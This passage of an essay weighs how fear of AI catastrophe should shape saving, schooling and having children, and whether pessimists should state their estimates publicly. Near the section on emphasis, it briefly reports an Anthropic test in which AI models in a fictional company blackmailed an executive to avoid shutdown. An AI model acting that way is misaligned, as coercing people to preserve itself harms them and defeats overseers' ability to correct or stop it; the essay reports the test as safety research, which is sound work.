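Other people with similar fears have changed less. In an online discussion, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person says they now expect advanced AI about 20 years sooner than they did a few months earlier, and compares the change to a terminal diagnosis. They sought counseling, took antidepressants and moved into AI work. They also spend more freely and throw more parties, but they are still saving for retirement.

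No published survey seems to have counted the people who have cut their savings, left university or put off children because they expect an AI catastrophe. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which many people interested in AI risk read, had 5,975 responses to its 2025 reader survey, but *ACX Survey Results 2025* doesn't appear to include such a figure. Press examples can't show how common these decisions are either, because journalists are more likely to write about someone who has stopped saving than about someone equally worried who hasn't.

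There is a better survey of saving, but it covers fear of losing a job, not fear of catastrophe. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses a national panel run by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In December 2024, 11% of workers expected to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next year, and a year later 21% did. After adjusting for income and other differences, workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than workers who didn't.

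It is surprising that workers worried about AI are more likely to expect to save less, because people who expect to lose their wages have a reason to save more while they can. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that many of the worried workers were already short of money. Workers who could afford less than the year before were about twice as likely as those worried about AI to expect to save less. The survey is therefore poor evidence that people have given up on the future.

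Elon Musk has said that saving for retirement will be irrelevant because AI will make everyone rich. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that when a Business Insider newsletter asked its readers about this, only 6% of the roughly 200 who replied said they would let AI take care of their retirement. This suggests that few people will rely on a prediction about AI when planning for retirement, though the readers chose whether to answer and the question was about abundance rather than catastrophe.

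### How much less should a worried person save?

Someone who puts p(doom) at 25% over the next 30 years thinks there is a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the danger is the same every year, the chance of getting through any one year is the 30th root of 0.75, or about 0.99, so the yearly risk, or hazard, is about 1%. A p(doom) of 90% over the same period gives a hazard of about 7.4%.

A yearly risk of catastrophe affects saving in the same way as extra impatience. If savings earn 4% a year after inflation, and there is a 1% chance each year that neither you nor the money survives, the effective return is about 3%. If the yearly risk is 7.4%, the effective return is a loss of nearly 4% a year.

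To see how much this should change a person's plans, suppose a worker has $80,000 to divide between this year and one year of retirement 30 years from now. The money earns no interest, and, as is commonly assumed, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to people when they spend twice as much. A worker who saw no danger would split the money evenly.

| P(doom) over 30 years | Yearly hazard | Spend now | Set aside for retirement |
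|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 5% | 0.2% | $40,500 | $39,500 |
| 25% | 1.0% | $42,900 | $37,100 |
| 50% | 2.3% | $46,900 | $33,100 |
| 90% | 7.4% | $60,800 | $19,200 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the AI safety leaders' median answer, the worker should save about 7% less. Even at 90%, they should save nearly half the normal amount, because a 10% chance of being old and penniless is worth guarding against. On this calculation, Soares's decision to save nothing in a 401(k) makes sense only if he is almost certain of catastrophe or has other money to live on.

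Roughly one in seven 35-year-old Americans will die before 65, yet few people think the other six were foolish to save. The comparison with AI extinction is imperfect, because someone who dies of cancer can leave their savings to their children, while after extinction nobody would be left to inherit them.

The danger probably varies from year to year. If it all falls within the next decade, a 25% p(doom) means a hazard of about 2.8% a year during that decade and none afterward. This timing doesn't change the case for saving money to use in 30 years, but it gives someone a stronger reason to move a trip planned for 2034 a little earlier.

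Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes a simpler rule, under which people multiply what they would otherwise have saved by the probability that transformative AI will *not* arrive before they retire. If that probability is 75%, a worker who would otherwise have saved $40,000 would save $30,000. If it is 10%, they would save $4,000, and have to live on that for a year if AI didn't arrive. The rule cuts savings too far because it ignores that each remaining dollar becomes more valuable as savings shrink.

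People seem to plan differently when they expect to die young. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, study how an expected catastrophe would affect saving and interest rates. In an earlier online version of the argument, Chow and colleagues note that Malawians saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. Malawians who had underestimated how long they were likely to live invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their estimates. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

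An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is a much less reliable basis for such decisions than a new treatment or a genetic test, but the studies are consistent with the weaker evidence that people saved less when they feared nuclear war.

### Futures in which savings matter more

The table covers only the cases where AI kills everyone or changes nothing. AI could also take a worker's job and leave them to live for decades without wages. In June 2026, half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*).

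Suppose the worker in the example might lose their wages early, so that the money set aside for one year would have to last two. An extra dollar of savings would then be worth four times as much as in an ordinary retirement. About an 8% chance of losing their wages early would cancel the effect of a 25% p(doom), and the worker should go back to saving $40,000. With a higher chance, they should save more than they would if AI didn't exist, which some people advise.

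Very fast economic growth could make saving either less or more important. If governments share the gains widely, nobody will need much of a pension. If the gains go mostly to people who own companies and land, a modest investment made now could be the only share a family ever gets. Things people still want but AI can't make more of, such as seaside land, might also become more expensive.

Some people plan to protect themselves by buying shares in AI companies, which might soar if AI makes their owners unemployable. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which investors pay extra for AI stocks for this reason. AI agents wrote everything in the paper except Chen's preface. Buying the shares is a reasonable way to insure against losing a job, but it won't help anyone if humanity goes extinct, and other worried investors may already have pushed up the price. Zvi Mowshowitz,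 who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, objects that buying shares in a company that needs money helps it build dangerous AI faster. He makes an exception for the biggest technology companies, which already have plenty of cash.

### Do interest rates show what investors expect?

If millions of investors expected doom or extraordinary growth, their choices should show up in interest rates. People who expect to be rich have as little reason to save as people who expect to be dead. When fewer people save, borrowers have to offer more. Economists summarize this in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

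r = ρ + σg

In the equation r = ρ + σg, r is the interest rate after inflation; ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they might die; g is economic growth; and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 30%, the interest rate would be 31%. A yearly chance of extinction raises ρ by the same amount, so a p(doom) of 25% over 30 years adds about one percentage point to the interest rate, and a p(doom) of 90% over the same period adds more than seven.

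The 30-year US interest rate after inflation was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By March 31, 2026, it was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, as Halperin says in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thinks rates have risen since the pandemic mostly because central banks were fighting inflation, and concludes that investors don't expect a transformation soon. If the formula is right, he has good evidence that investors as a group don't put p(doom) at 90%. But they could put it at 25%, because that would add only one percentage point to rates, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves them.

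The formula may not be right, though. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas the simple theory predicts that impressive models should raise rates. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

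In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release made investors lower their estimate of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. It would be odd if investors kept seeing better AI and concluding that both outcomes were less likely.

Other economists have offered more plausible explanations. In Caleb Maresca's model, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The rate can fall because the gains go to people who own risky assets, and the households that buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI makes government debt safer, since faster growth would make it easier to repay. Investors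 would then accept a lower rate.

These explanations all fit falling rates but imply very different beliefs about the future. Someone deciding whether to keep paying into a pension therefore can't get the answer from the bond market.

### What if the forecast is wrong?

The best-known advice on these decisions is *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023). Mowshowitz thought that AGI, if built reasonably soon, would very likely wipe out everything of value, but his main message was "Normal Life is Worth Living." He told readers to keep saving, have children if they wanted them, and avoid large debts other than a mortgage.

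Mowshowitz recalls that RAND Corporation employees who planned for nuclear war didn't pay into their retirement accounts. One of them was Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers and lived to 92. People have made similar mistakes over AI. Mowshowitz mentions Cate Hall, who acted on confident predictions that didn't come true and later admitted it publicly. He also cites someone who knew of dozens of such cases.

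People who don't save can partly correct the mistake if they notice it early, but someone who notices at 60 has lost decades of growth. Saving too much is easier to correct. An American who empties a retirement account early usually pays a 10% penalty plus income tax, but Mowshowitz points out that after enough years the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. If a catastrophe did look near, a saver could still spend most of the money.

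Critics sometimes ask why people who expect doom don't borrow as much as they can, since they won't have to pay it back. One reason is that they may well have to. If p(doom) is 90% over 30 years, with the same risk each year, a borrower has a 46% chance of surviving until a ten-year loan falls due. At 8% interest, a $20,000 loan would have grown to about $43,000 by then. With a p(doom) of 25%, the chance of having to repay it is 91%. A fixed-rate mortgage is more defensible, since the borrower gets a house to live in and gains if growth or fear pushes interest rates up later.

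Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who think markets underestimate AI could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety. This makes more sense than borrowing for a holiday because the spending might reduce the danger. But an ordinary person who borrowed this way could be bankrupt in 2035, when their help might be most useful.

For a student, the chance of dying before graduation is usually a weak reason to drop out. Even a p(doom) of 90% over 30 years implies only a 14% chance of catastrophe in the next two years, if the risk is the same every year. Jurković's argument about automation is stronger. Suppose finishing a degree takes two years, costs $100,000 in fees and lost wages, and then raises the graduate's pay by $25,000 a year. The degree pays for itself six years from now. A student who cares only about money and is confident that AI will take over most jobs before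 then would be better off leaving.

But a student has more to lose by leaving. If they leave and jobs survive, they may earn less for 40 years, whereas if they stay and jobs disappear, they have lost two years and some money. A leave of absence is a good compromise because many universities will take a student back. Blair also had a job in AI safety to go to when she left.

Health is the easiest case. Most of the benefit of exercising or quitting smoking doesn't depend on living to 90, and anyone who hopes that AI will cure diseases has an extra reason to try to live long enough to benefit.

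Some of Mowshowitz's advice has dated. He recommended learning to code over most other things, but programming is now among the jobs most exposed to AI. He also advised against just having a good time while you can, arguing that the fun would feel empty after a few months or a year, though he had no data for this and admitted that people differ. A more persuasive reason is that drastic choices make it harder to admit a mistake. Someone who has given up a career because they expect the world to end will find it painful to look fairly at evidence that they were wrong.

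### Having and raising children

Having a child is irreversible, while a person who decides against it can change their mind for only some years. A 28-year-old who is unsure can wait three years and will know much more about AI by then. A 40-year-old who waits that long may no longer be able to have a child.

In February 2024, Julia Wise, a mother of three in Boston, published *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She thought that a reasonably happy life that ends early is better than no life at all. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. If the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 30 years is 25%, a baby born today has about an 84% chance of reaching 18 without one. If the chance of catastrophe is 90%, the baby's chance falls to about 25%. Wise's argument doesn't depend on children growing up, since she thought even five or ten more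 years would be very worthwhile for hers.

She acknowledged that this assumes death is the worst that can happen, and that she hadn't thought through the possibility of a dystopia in which people live on in misery. Someone who takes that possibility seriously has a much better reason to hesitate than someone who fears a sudden end.

One commenter doubted that a reasonably happy life was a safe assumption, and wondered what the survivors of Hiroshima and their children would say. Another objected to Wise's story about a friend whose parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether the risk of nuclear war made it wrong to have a baby. "Fortunately for my friend," Wise wrote, the priest said it was fine. Only people whose parents went ahead are around to feel fortunate, so the story can't show that couples who decided against having a baby were wrong.

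Wise made small changes to how she raised her children. She tried to be "more grasshopper, less ant," with more hugs and more travel, even when it meant missing school. But the children still went to school, partly because the pandemic had convinced her they wouldn't be happier at home. She also didn't want to be a crackpot who failed to prepare them for a fairly normal future. One parent who replied wanted to be more of an ant, and planned to leave their own children a nest egg in case hard work no longer let people get ahead.

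*The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025), published in New York magazine in October 2025, treated Wise's essay as an early example of a new kind of parental anxiety. By then, Wise and her husband had become more concerned about how their children would fare as AI development sped up.

People who could work on AI safety have a harder choice about whether to have children, because raising a child takes time they could spend trying to prevent the catastrophe. Mowshowitz would consider advising against having children only for a handful of people whose work is unusually important. Wise thought it would be corrosive if people in the field came to see childlessness as a sign of dedication.

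One contributor to the discussion of shorter timelines spends two-thirds of the time working in San Francisco, away from a wife and child in Boston, and would probably have settled in Boston under the 30-year timelines of 2019. If the forecast is right and the work doesn't help, the family may be giving up some of its last years together. Short timelines are therefore a good reason to be in San Francisco only if the work has a real chance of changing what happens.

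## Should pessimists say publicly how pessimistic they are?

Anyone who plans a career or a family around AI forecasts needs experts to say what they actually believe. In a resignation post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, said that more senior employees are generally more worried.

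If Coxon and Marks are right, the people building AI sound less worried in public than they are. Some people in AI safety call this dishonest, while others think pessimists already say too much.

### The "cult of despair"

The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* describes an argument that began with screenshots from PauseAI's chat server, where people wrote of "months of grief", of trouble sleeping and eating, and of panicking for six months "to save my family". Yann LeCun, then at Meta, responded that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate". He accepted that fear can focus people on finding solutions, but thought doom forecasts did the opposite by convincing people that no solution existed. François Chollet, then at Google, had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would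 kill them within 10 to 20 years. Others had stopped because they expected AI to make everyone rich, and he called both groups cults.

The screenshots are good evidence that people were distressed, but do little to show that they were passive. These people had joined a campaigning group's server, and someone who spends six months panicking about how to save their family has not given up. LeCun also complained that a small number of well-funded radicals had major influence on regulators, so he evidently thought some pessimists were very active.

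Pessimistic forecasts can distress people, which is a reason for pessimists to hold back even if nobody becomes passive. Doctors used to reason this way about cancer. In a 1961 survey, about 90% of American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had it. By 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. Treatments had improved in the meantime, so patients who knew their diagnosis had more to decide.

A doctor gives bad news to one patient and can see how they take it, whereas a post on X can reach millions of strangers, including children and people with anxiety. Pessimists therefore have good reason to consider where they publish a grim forecast and what they say alongside it, but this doesn't justify giving a senator a falsely low estimate of the risk.

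### Can a belief in doom make itself true?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the view that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". To see how it could be self-fulfilling, suppose humanity has a 60% chance of survival if safety researchers keep working and a 10% chance if they all quit. If a famous forecaster announces a 90% chance of doom and persuades them to quit, her forecast will be accurate, but so would a forecast of 40% if they kept working.

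Accuracy alone doesn't determine which number the forecaster should publish, but she can publish both as conditional forecasts: a 40% chance of catastrophe if people keep working and a 90% chance if they quit. This is more informative than either number alone, and it gives researchers a reason to stay.

Now suppose the chance of survival is 2% if they work and 1% if they quit. Her forecast can't do much harm by discouraging them, because their work would have made little difference. So a doom forecast is most likely to fulfill itself when effort matters a lot, and in that case the forecaster can also encourage people by truthfully telling them that their effort matters.

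Amodei uses "doomerism" to mean both a belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He thinks some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 politicians were paying more attention to AI's opportunities than to its dangers. He still wants to warn people, and wrote his essay to "jolt people awake". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his optimism depends on AI leaders and governments being candid with the public.

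Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this history in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and also on people's habit of treating each year without a disaster as proof that the warnings were overblown. He admits that his own side made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but thinks most people who gave warnings were remarkably restrained. "At some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying," he writes. As an example, he cites Amodei's use of "autonomy risks" for the danger that AI takes over.

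Nobody has measured how much the pessimists' tone contributed to the backlash. Companies that expect to lose money from a law have a reason to fight it even if its supporters speak politely, but wild statements give them something to quote against it.

Amodei also made a discouraging prediction in his essay, writing that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. Eight months later he asked American AI companies to slow down together. If officials had believed his January prediction, they would have had little reason to try to slow AI.

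### Respectability and investment

The AI researcher David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that, until recently, most academics dismissed AI alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how neural networks work, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. A researcher who opens a meeting by putting the chance of extinction at 90% may therefore never get to explain the evidence. Many people who advise governments talk about more familiar dangers instead.

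Nate Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argues that pessimists who hold back have misjudged their audience. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares thinks speakers often cause the reaction they fear, because listeners notice when someone is ashamed of a belief.

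His other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so publicly. Those who refused probably had the most to lose, so the endorsements don't show that blunt talk is safe for people in their position.

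Soares and a friend who helped write SB 1047, a California AI bill, drew opposite lessons from the governor's veto. As Soares describes it, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and he had advised the people writing it to say much more about extinction. His friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid to make sense. In his view, politicians took it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry because people who expect everyone to die don't usually ask for annual reports.

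Buck Shlegeris asked who would have opposed the weak bill but supported a stronger one. The companies and investors who lobbied against the weak bill were unlikely to. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. That trade-off is sensible if there are ten years to pass a better law, but if there are only three, a modest law now might be worth more.

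They disagreed less about tone. Shlegeris warned that people feel insulted or trapped when a speaker treats a disputed claim as obvious. He recommended stating the concern plainly and making clear which parts a listener might reasonably doubt. Soares agreed, and said that by courage he meant naming the real problem, which a speaker can do while telling a senator that he is free to disagree.

Jensen Huang worries instead that constant talk of doom scares people away from investing in AI, including in work that would make it safer. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that money would buy, so he has an obvious interest in saying this. He could still be right that a company short of cash would cut its safety testing. But total investment is a poor measure of safety. If warnings halved spending on more powerful models and cut spending on safety by a tenth, safety researchers would have more time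 to catch up.

Warnings may not put investors off at all. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour argues that they attract money, because a machine powerful enough to kill everyone sounds worth a huge share of society's resources. His argument contradicts Huang's about the overall effect.

### The right to know

People can't object to a gamble they haven't heard about. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that the companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such AI.

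This argument applies most strongly to people like Coxon and Hubinger, because an employee of an AI company may be helping to create the risk, while a blogger who privately expects doom isn't putting anyone in danger. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats Hubinger's statement as a threat. That is unfair to Hubinger, who wasn't demanding anything, but eight billion people did not agree to a 10% risk by reading about it. They can refuse only through their governments, and for that they need to know what the companies' own staff think.

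### When everyone softens the number

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour's *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) makes the harshest case for candor. Leahy and Alfour had met many people who privately thought that progress toward AGI should stop but publicly supported only what seemed politically possible. They call this lying because it predictably leaves others with false beliefs, and they argue that it also makes honesty harder for everyone else. AI companies could call a halt extreme, and listeners told Leahy and Alfour that even most of the AI safety community disagreed with them.

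Suppose ten researchers each privately put p(doom) at 30%. The first says 10% to sound reasonable. The second would now look extreme at 30%, so she says 10% too, and so do the rest. A minister who consults all ten hears 10% from each. If the minister later learns that researchers understate their estimates, she might triple every estimate she hears, including one from a researcher who really believes 10%.

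Exaggerating the risk does the same damage. If some researchers give high probabilities of catastrophe to show commitment, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, a colleague who privately puts the risk at 2% should also say so.

In the most popular reply to Leahy and Alfour on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected to the word "lying", pointing out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour mentions a critic who argued that leaving things out isn't lying, since otherwise the courtroom oath wouldn't need to mention "the whole truth". The critic may be right that omission isn't lying, but courts ask for the whole truth because avoiding lies isn't enough when a lot is at stake.

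Some moderates also believe what they say in public. Much of the 2023 argument concerned responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. One commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* thought that such policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them and companies carried them out well. Someone who believes that can sincerely prefer them to a halt. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, one participant agreed that people distort everyone's evidence when they hide their beliefs. But since moving to Washington she had become more sympathetic to people who work with the government, and she no longer thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the right words.

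The dispute is easier to follow if we distinguish lying from silence, emphasis and tone. Suppose a researcher with a p(doom) of 20% is meeting a senator.

| Choice | What she does | What the senator may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Says her estimate is 2% | That she thinks the risk is small |
| Silence | Never mentions extinction | That she isn't worried about it |
| Emphasis | Spends the hour on AI-designed viruses, a smaller worry for her | That viruses are her main concern |
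| Tone | Says 20% calmly and politely | Perhaps that it isn't urgent, though he has the number |

People in this dispute mostly argue about silence and emphasis. Almost nobody defends lying, and Soares doesn't object to a polite tone. Silence does little harm if the pessimist says openly that she would rather not give a number, because the senator then knows something is missing. Emphasis is harder to judge, since nobody can say everything in an hour. A fair test is whether she would be embarrassed if the senator later found out what worried her most.

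People can also choose what to emphasize in order to alarm their audience. In one Anthropic test, AI models in a fictional company blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said the point was to have results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Choosing a vivid example is honest if the speaker also explains that the situation was artificial.

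A candid view can also be too qualified for a blunt slogan. One commenter on Soares's essay, writing from the position of someone with a p(doom) of about 25%, said he couldn't honestly tell people that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop". He thought a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures worse, and compared it to Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's rule without knowing what would replace it. But another commenter noticed that people with such doubts often tell outsiders that stopping is naive without adding that they would stop if they could, even though they could say both.

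### What 125 British lawmakers show

Alfour later helped to test blunt warnings in Britain. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (February 2026), he recalls policy experts telling his campaign group, ControlAI, that it couldn't talk to politicians about extinction. The group briefed more than 150 lawmakers about it anyway, and 112 supported its campaign. Alfour concludes that persuading lawmakers is the easiest step, and that it is harder to get their attention and then find something for them to do.

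By May 5, 2026, the number of supporters had reached 125, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat in the Westminster Parliament and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three people working on briefings. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. Others signed without one, so dividing supporters by briefings would exaggerate how persuasive the meetings were. The assessment discloses a conflict of interest, since it was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI.

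These numbers refute the claim that lawmakers will stop listening if anyone mentions extinction. They are weaker evidence on whether lawmakers would accept a high p(doom), because the statement the lawmakers signed doesn't include one, and a lawmaker with a p(doom) of 1% could sign it. The statement notes that Nobel laureates and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, but its own claim is only that superintelligence would "compromise national and global security". Its signatories also ask the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI.

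Signing also takes little effort. One critic counted only 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among the first 112 supporters. He searched for what five of them had said about AI and found that one had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centers. But ControlAI can also point to activity in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January, and in March a group of MPs from several parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. As of May, the Commons had not yet considered the amendment.

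Nobody briefed a similar group of lawmakers in softer language, so we can't tell whether being blunt won more support. ControlAI may have succeeded because it asked so many people, in which case an equally persistent group with a milder message might have done as well.

### Blunder, marketing or overdue?

Evan Hubinger's post in September, with its estimate of over 10% and its admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, is the best recent test of these arguments. Many people called it a "communications gaffe", Axios reports, and many others called it fear marketing.

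Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, explains why Hubinger's public figure of 10% might have been a blunder. Most people assume that a number from someone with Hubinger's job title is an expert estimate. But there are no past cases to base such estimates on, as Narayanan and Kapoor also point out. Gold also cites the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thinks it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear of AI catastrophe.

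Words can be even more misleading than numbers, so leaving out the number wouldn't have solved the problem. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Gold's point is a better argument for saying "this is a guess" than for saying nothing. Hubinger partly did this by writing "I personally think".

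One version of the marketing theory holds that frightening claims make the product sound powerful and push up the share price. Another holds that they invite regulation that only the largest companies can afford. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites the 2024 round of Grace and colleagues' survey, in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. He also notes that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that researchers have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s.

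This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere. It doesn't fully rebut Ball's claim in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men building things nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. A sincere warning can also be good for business, but we can't judge whether it is true from either its sincerity or its commercial benefit. And a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to announce that it had no plan for controlling its main product.

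People who thought the post was overdue could point to the public's surprise. Hinton and others had been giving similar numbers for years, but Axios reported that millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction. If company staff had spoken this plainly all along, the post would hardly have been news.

Forlini quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear would lead to "terrible policy". She also quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who noted that Coxon had revealed nothing secret about either company. Forlini agrees that Coxon should have been more specific, but she thinks the public needs to hear from insiders and that a post without much detail may make it easier for other researchers to speak up.

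### Predictions as power

In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) thinks people give such forecasts too much respect, whether they are candid or not. She describes many predictions as power plays that contain "veiled orders". A tech executive who says his product will change everything wants you to buy it, and his prediction comes true if enough people do. An executive who says it could kill everyone may want you to put him in charge of controlling it. Believing him uncritically amounts to "obeying in advance". She recommends asking who benefits from a prediction, what data it rests on, and whether the forecaster's social circle has distorted their judgment.

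These questions are worth asking about reassuring forecasts too. Huang profits from optimism about AI at least as obviously as Anthropic might profit from fear. But the answers are evidence about the forecaster, who can have a bad motive and still be right.

Véliz also writes that predictions fulfill themselves only if people believe them and act accordingly. That is true of a sales forecast, but a warning can come true because people don't believe it. If a bridge is about to collapse, an engineer's prediction of deaths comes true when people disbelieve it and drive across.

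Her criticism works better against forecasts that present a choice as inevitable. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) similarly complains that companies tell people to get on board with ordinary AI products or be left behind, which hides the fact that somebody decided to build the technology that way. In a British survey by her institute, 70% of respondents said it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI. "AI will probably kill us" has the same fault, because it leaves out that people would have to build the AI first. "AI will probably kill us if these companies build superintelligence" makes clear who is making the decision.

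### One number, two honest sentences

Suppose the researcher with a p(doom) of 20% decides to tell the senator. She could say, "I think there's a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050."

Or she could say, "I think there's a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050. I think there's a 40% chance that governments will block superintelligence until someone shows it's safe. I'd put the risk at about 5% if they do and about 30% if they don't."

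Both sentences are honest, and they give the same overall probability, since 40% of 5% plus 60% of 30% is 20%. From the longer one, the senator also learns that he might be able to do something, and frightening messages tend to work better when they include that. One might suspect her of adding the hopeful clause just to make bad news easier to accept.

Spin usually leaves the information unchanged. "We have an 80% chance of surviving" and "we have a 20% chance of dying" give the same information, but people react to them differently. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, more people chose surgery for lung cancer when they read how many patients survived it than when they read how many died. The researcher's longer sentence does add information, because the senator can work out the 20% from the other three numbers but not the other way around.

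She could still misuse it. If she said only that the risk would be 5% with government controls, he might not realize that she expects no such controls. She might also be tempted to invent a hopeful condition because audiences like one. To check for this, she can ask herself whether she would include the condition if it were discouraging. If she thought the risk was 19% with controls and 21% without, she should say that too, even though it would disappoint anyone campaigning for controls.

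The longer sentence also requires more guesswork, which would strengthen Gold's complaint. She can answer it by rounding her numbers, calling them guesses and saying what they are based on. The date matters too, because forecasts change as people repeat them. Hubinger said "within the next decade" and Coxon "by the end of the decade", and within a week Véliz was discussing a more than 10% chance of destruction by 2030.

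Some pessimists can't honestly offer much hope. A researcher who puts p(doom) at 95% whatever governments do can't tell people that better policy would lower the risk, so for that person candor and kindness conflict. They don't have to volunteer the number to every anxious student they meet, but if someone asks, they can give it truthfully, along with the reasons they might be wrong and how likely they think that is.
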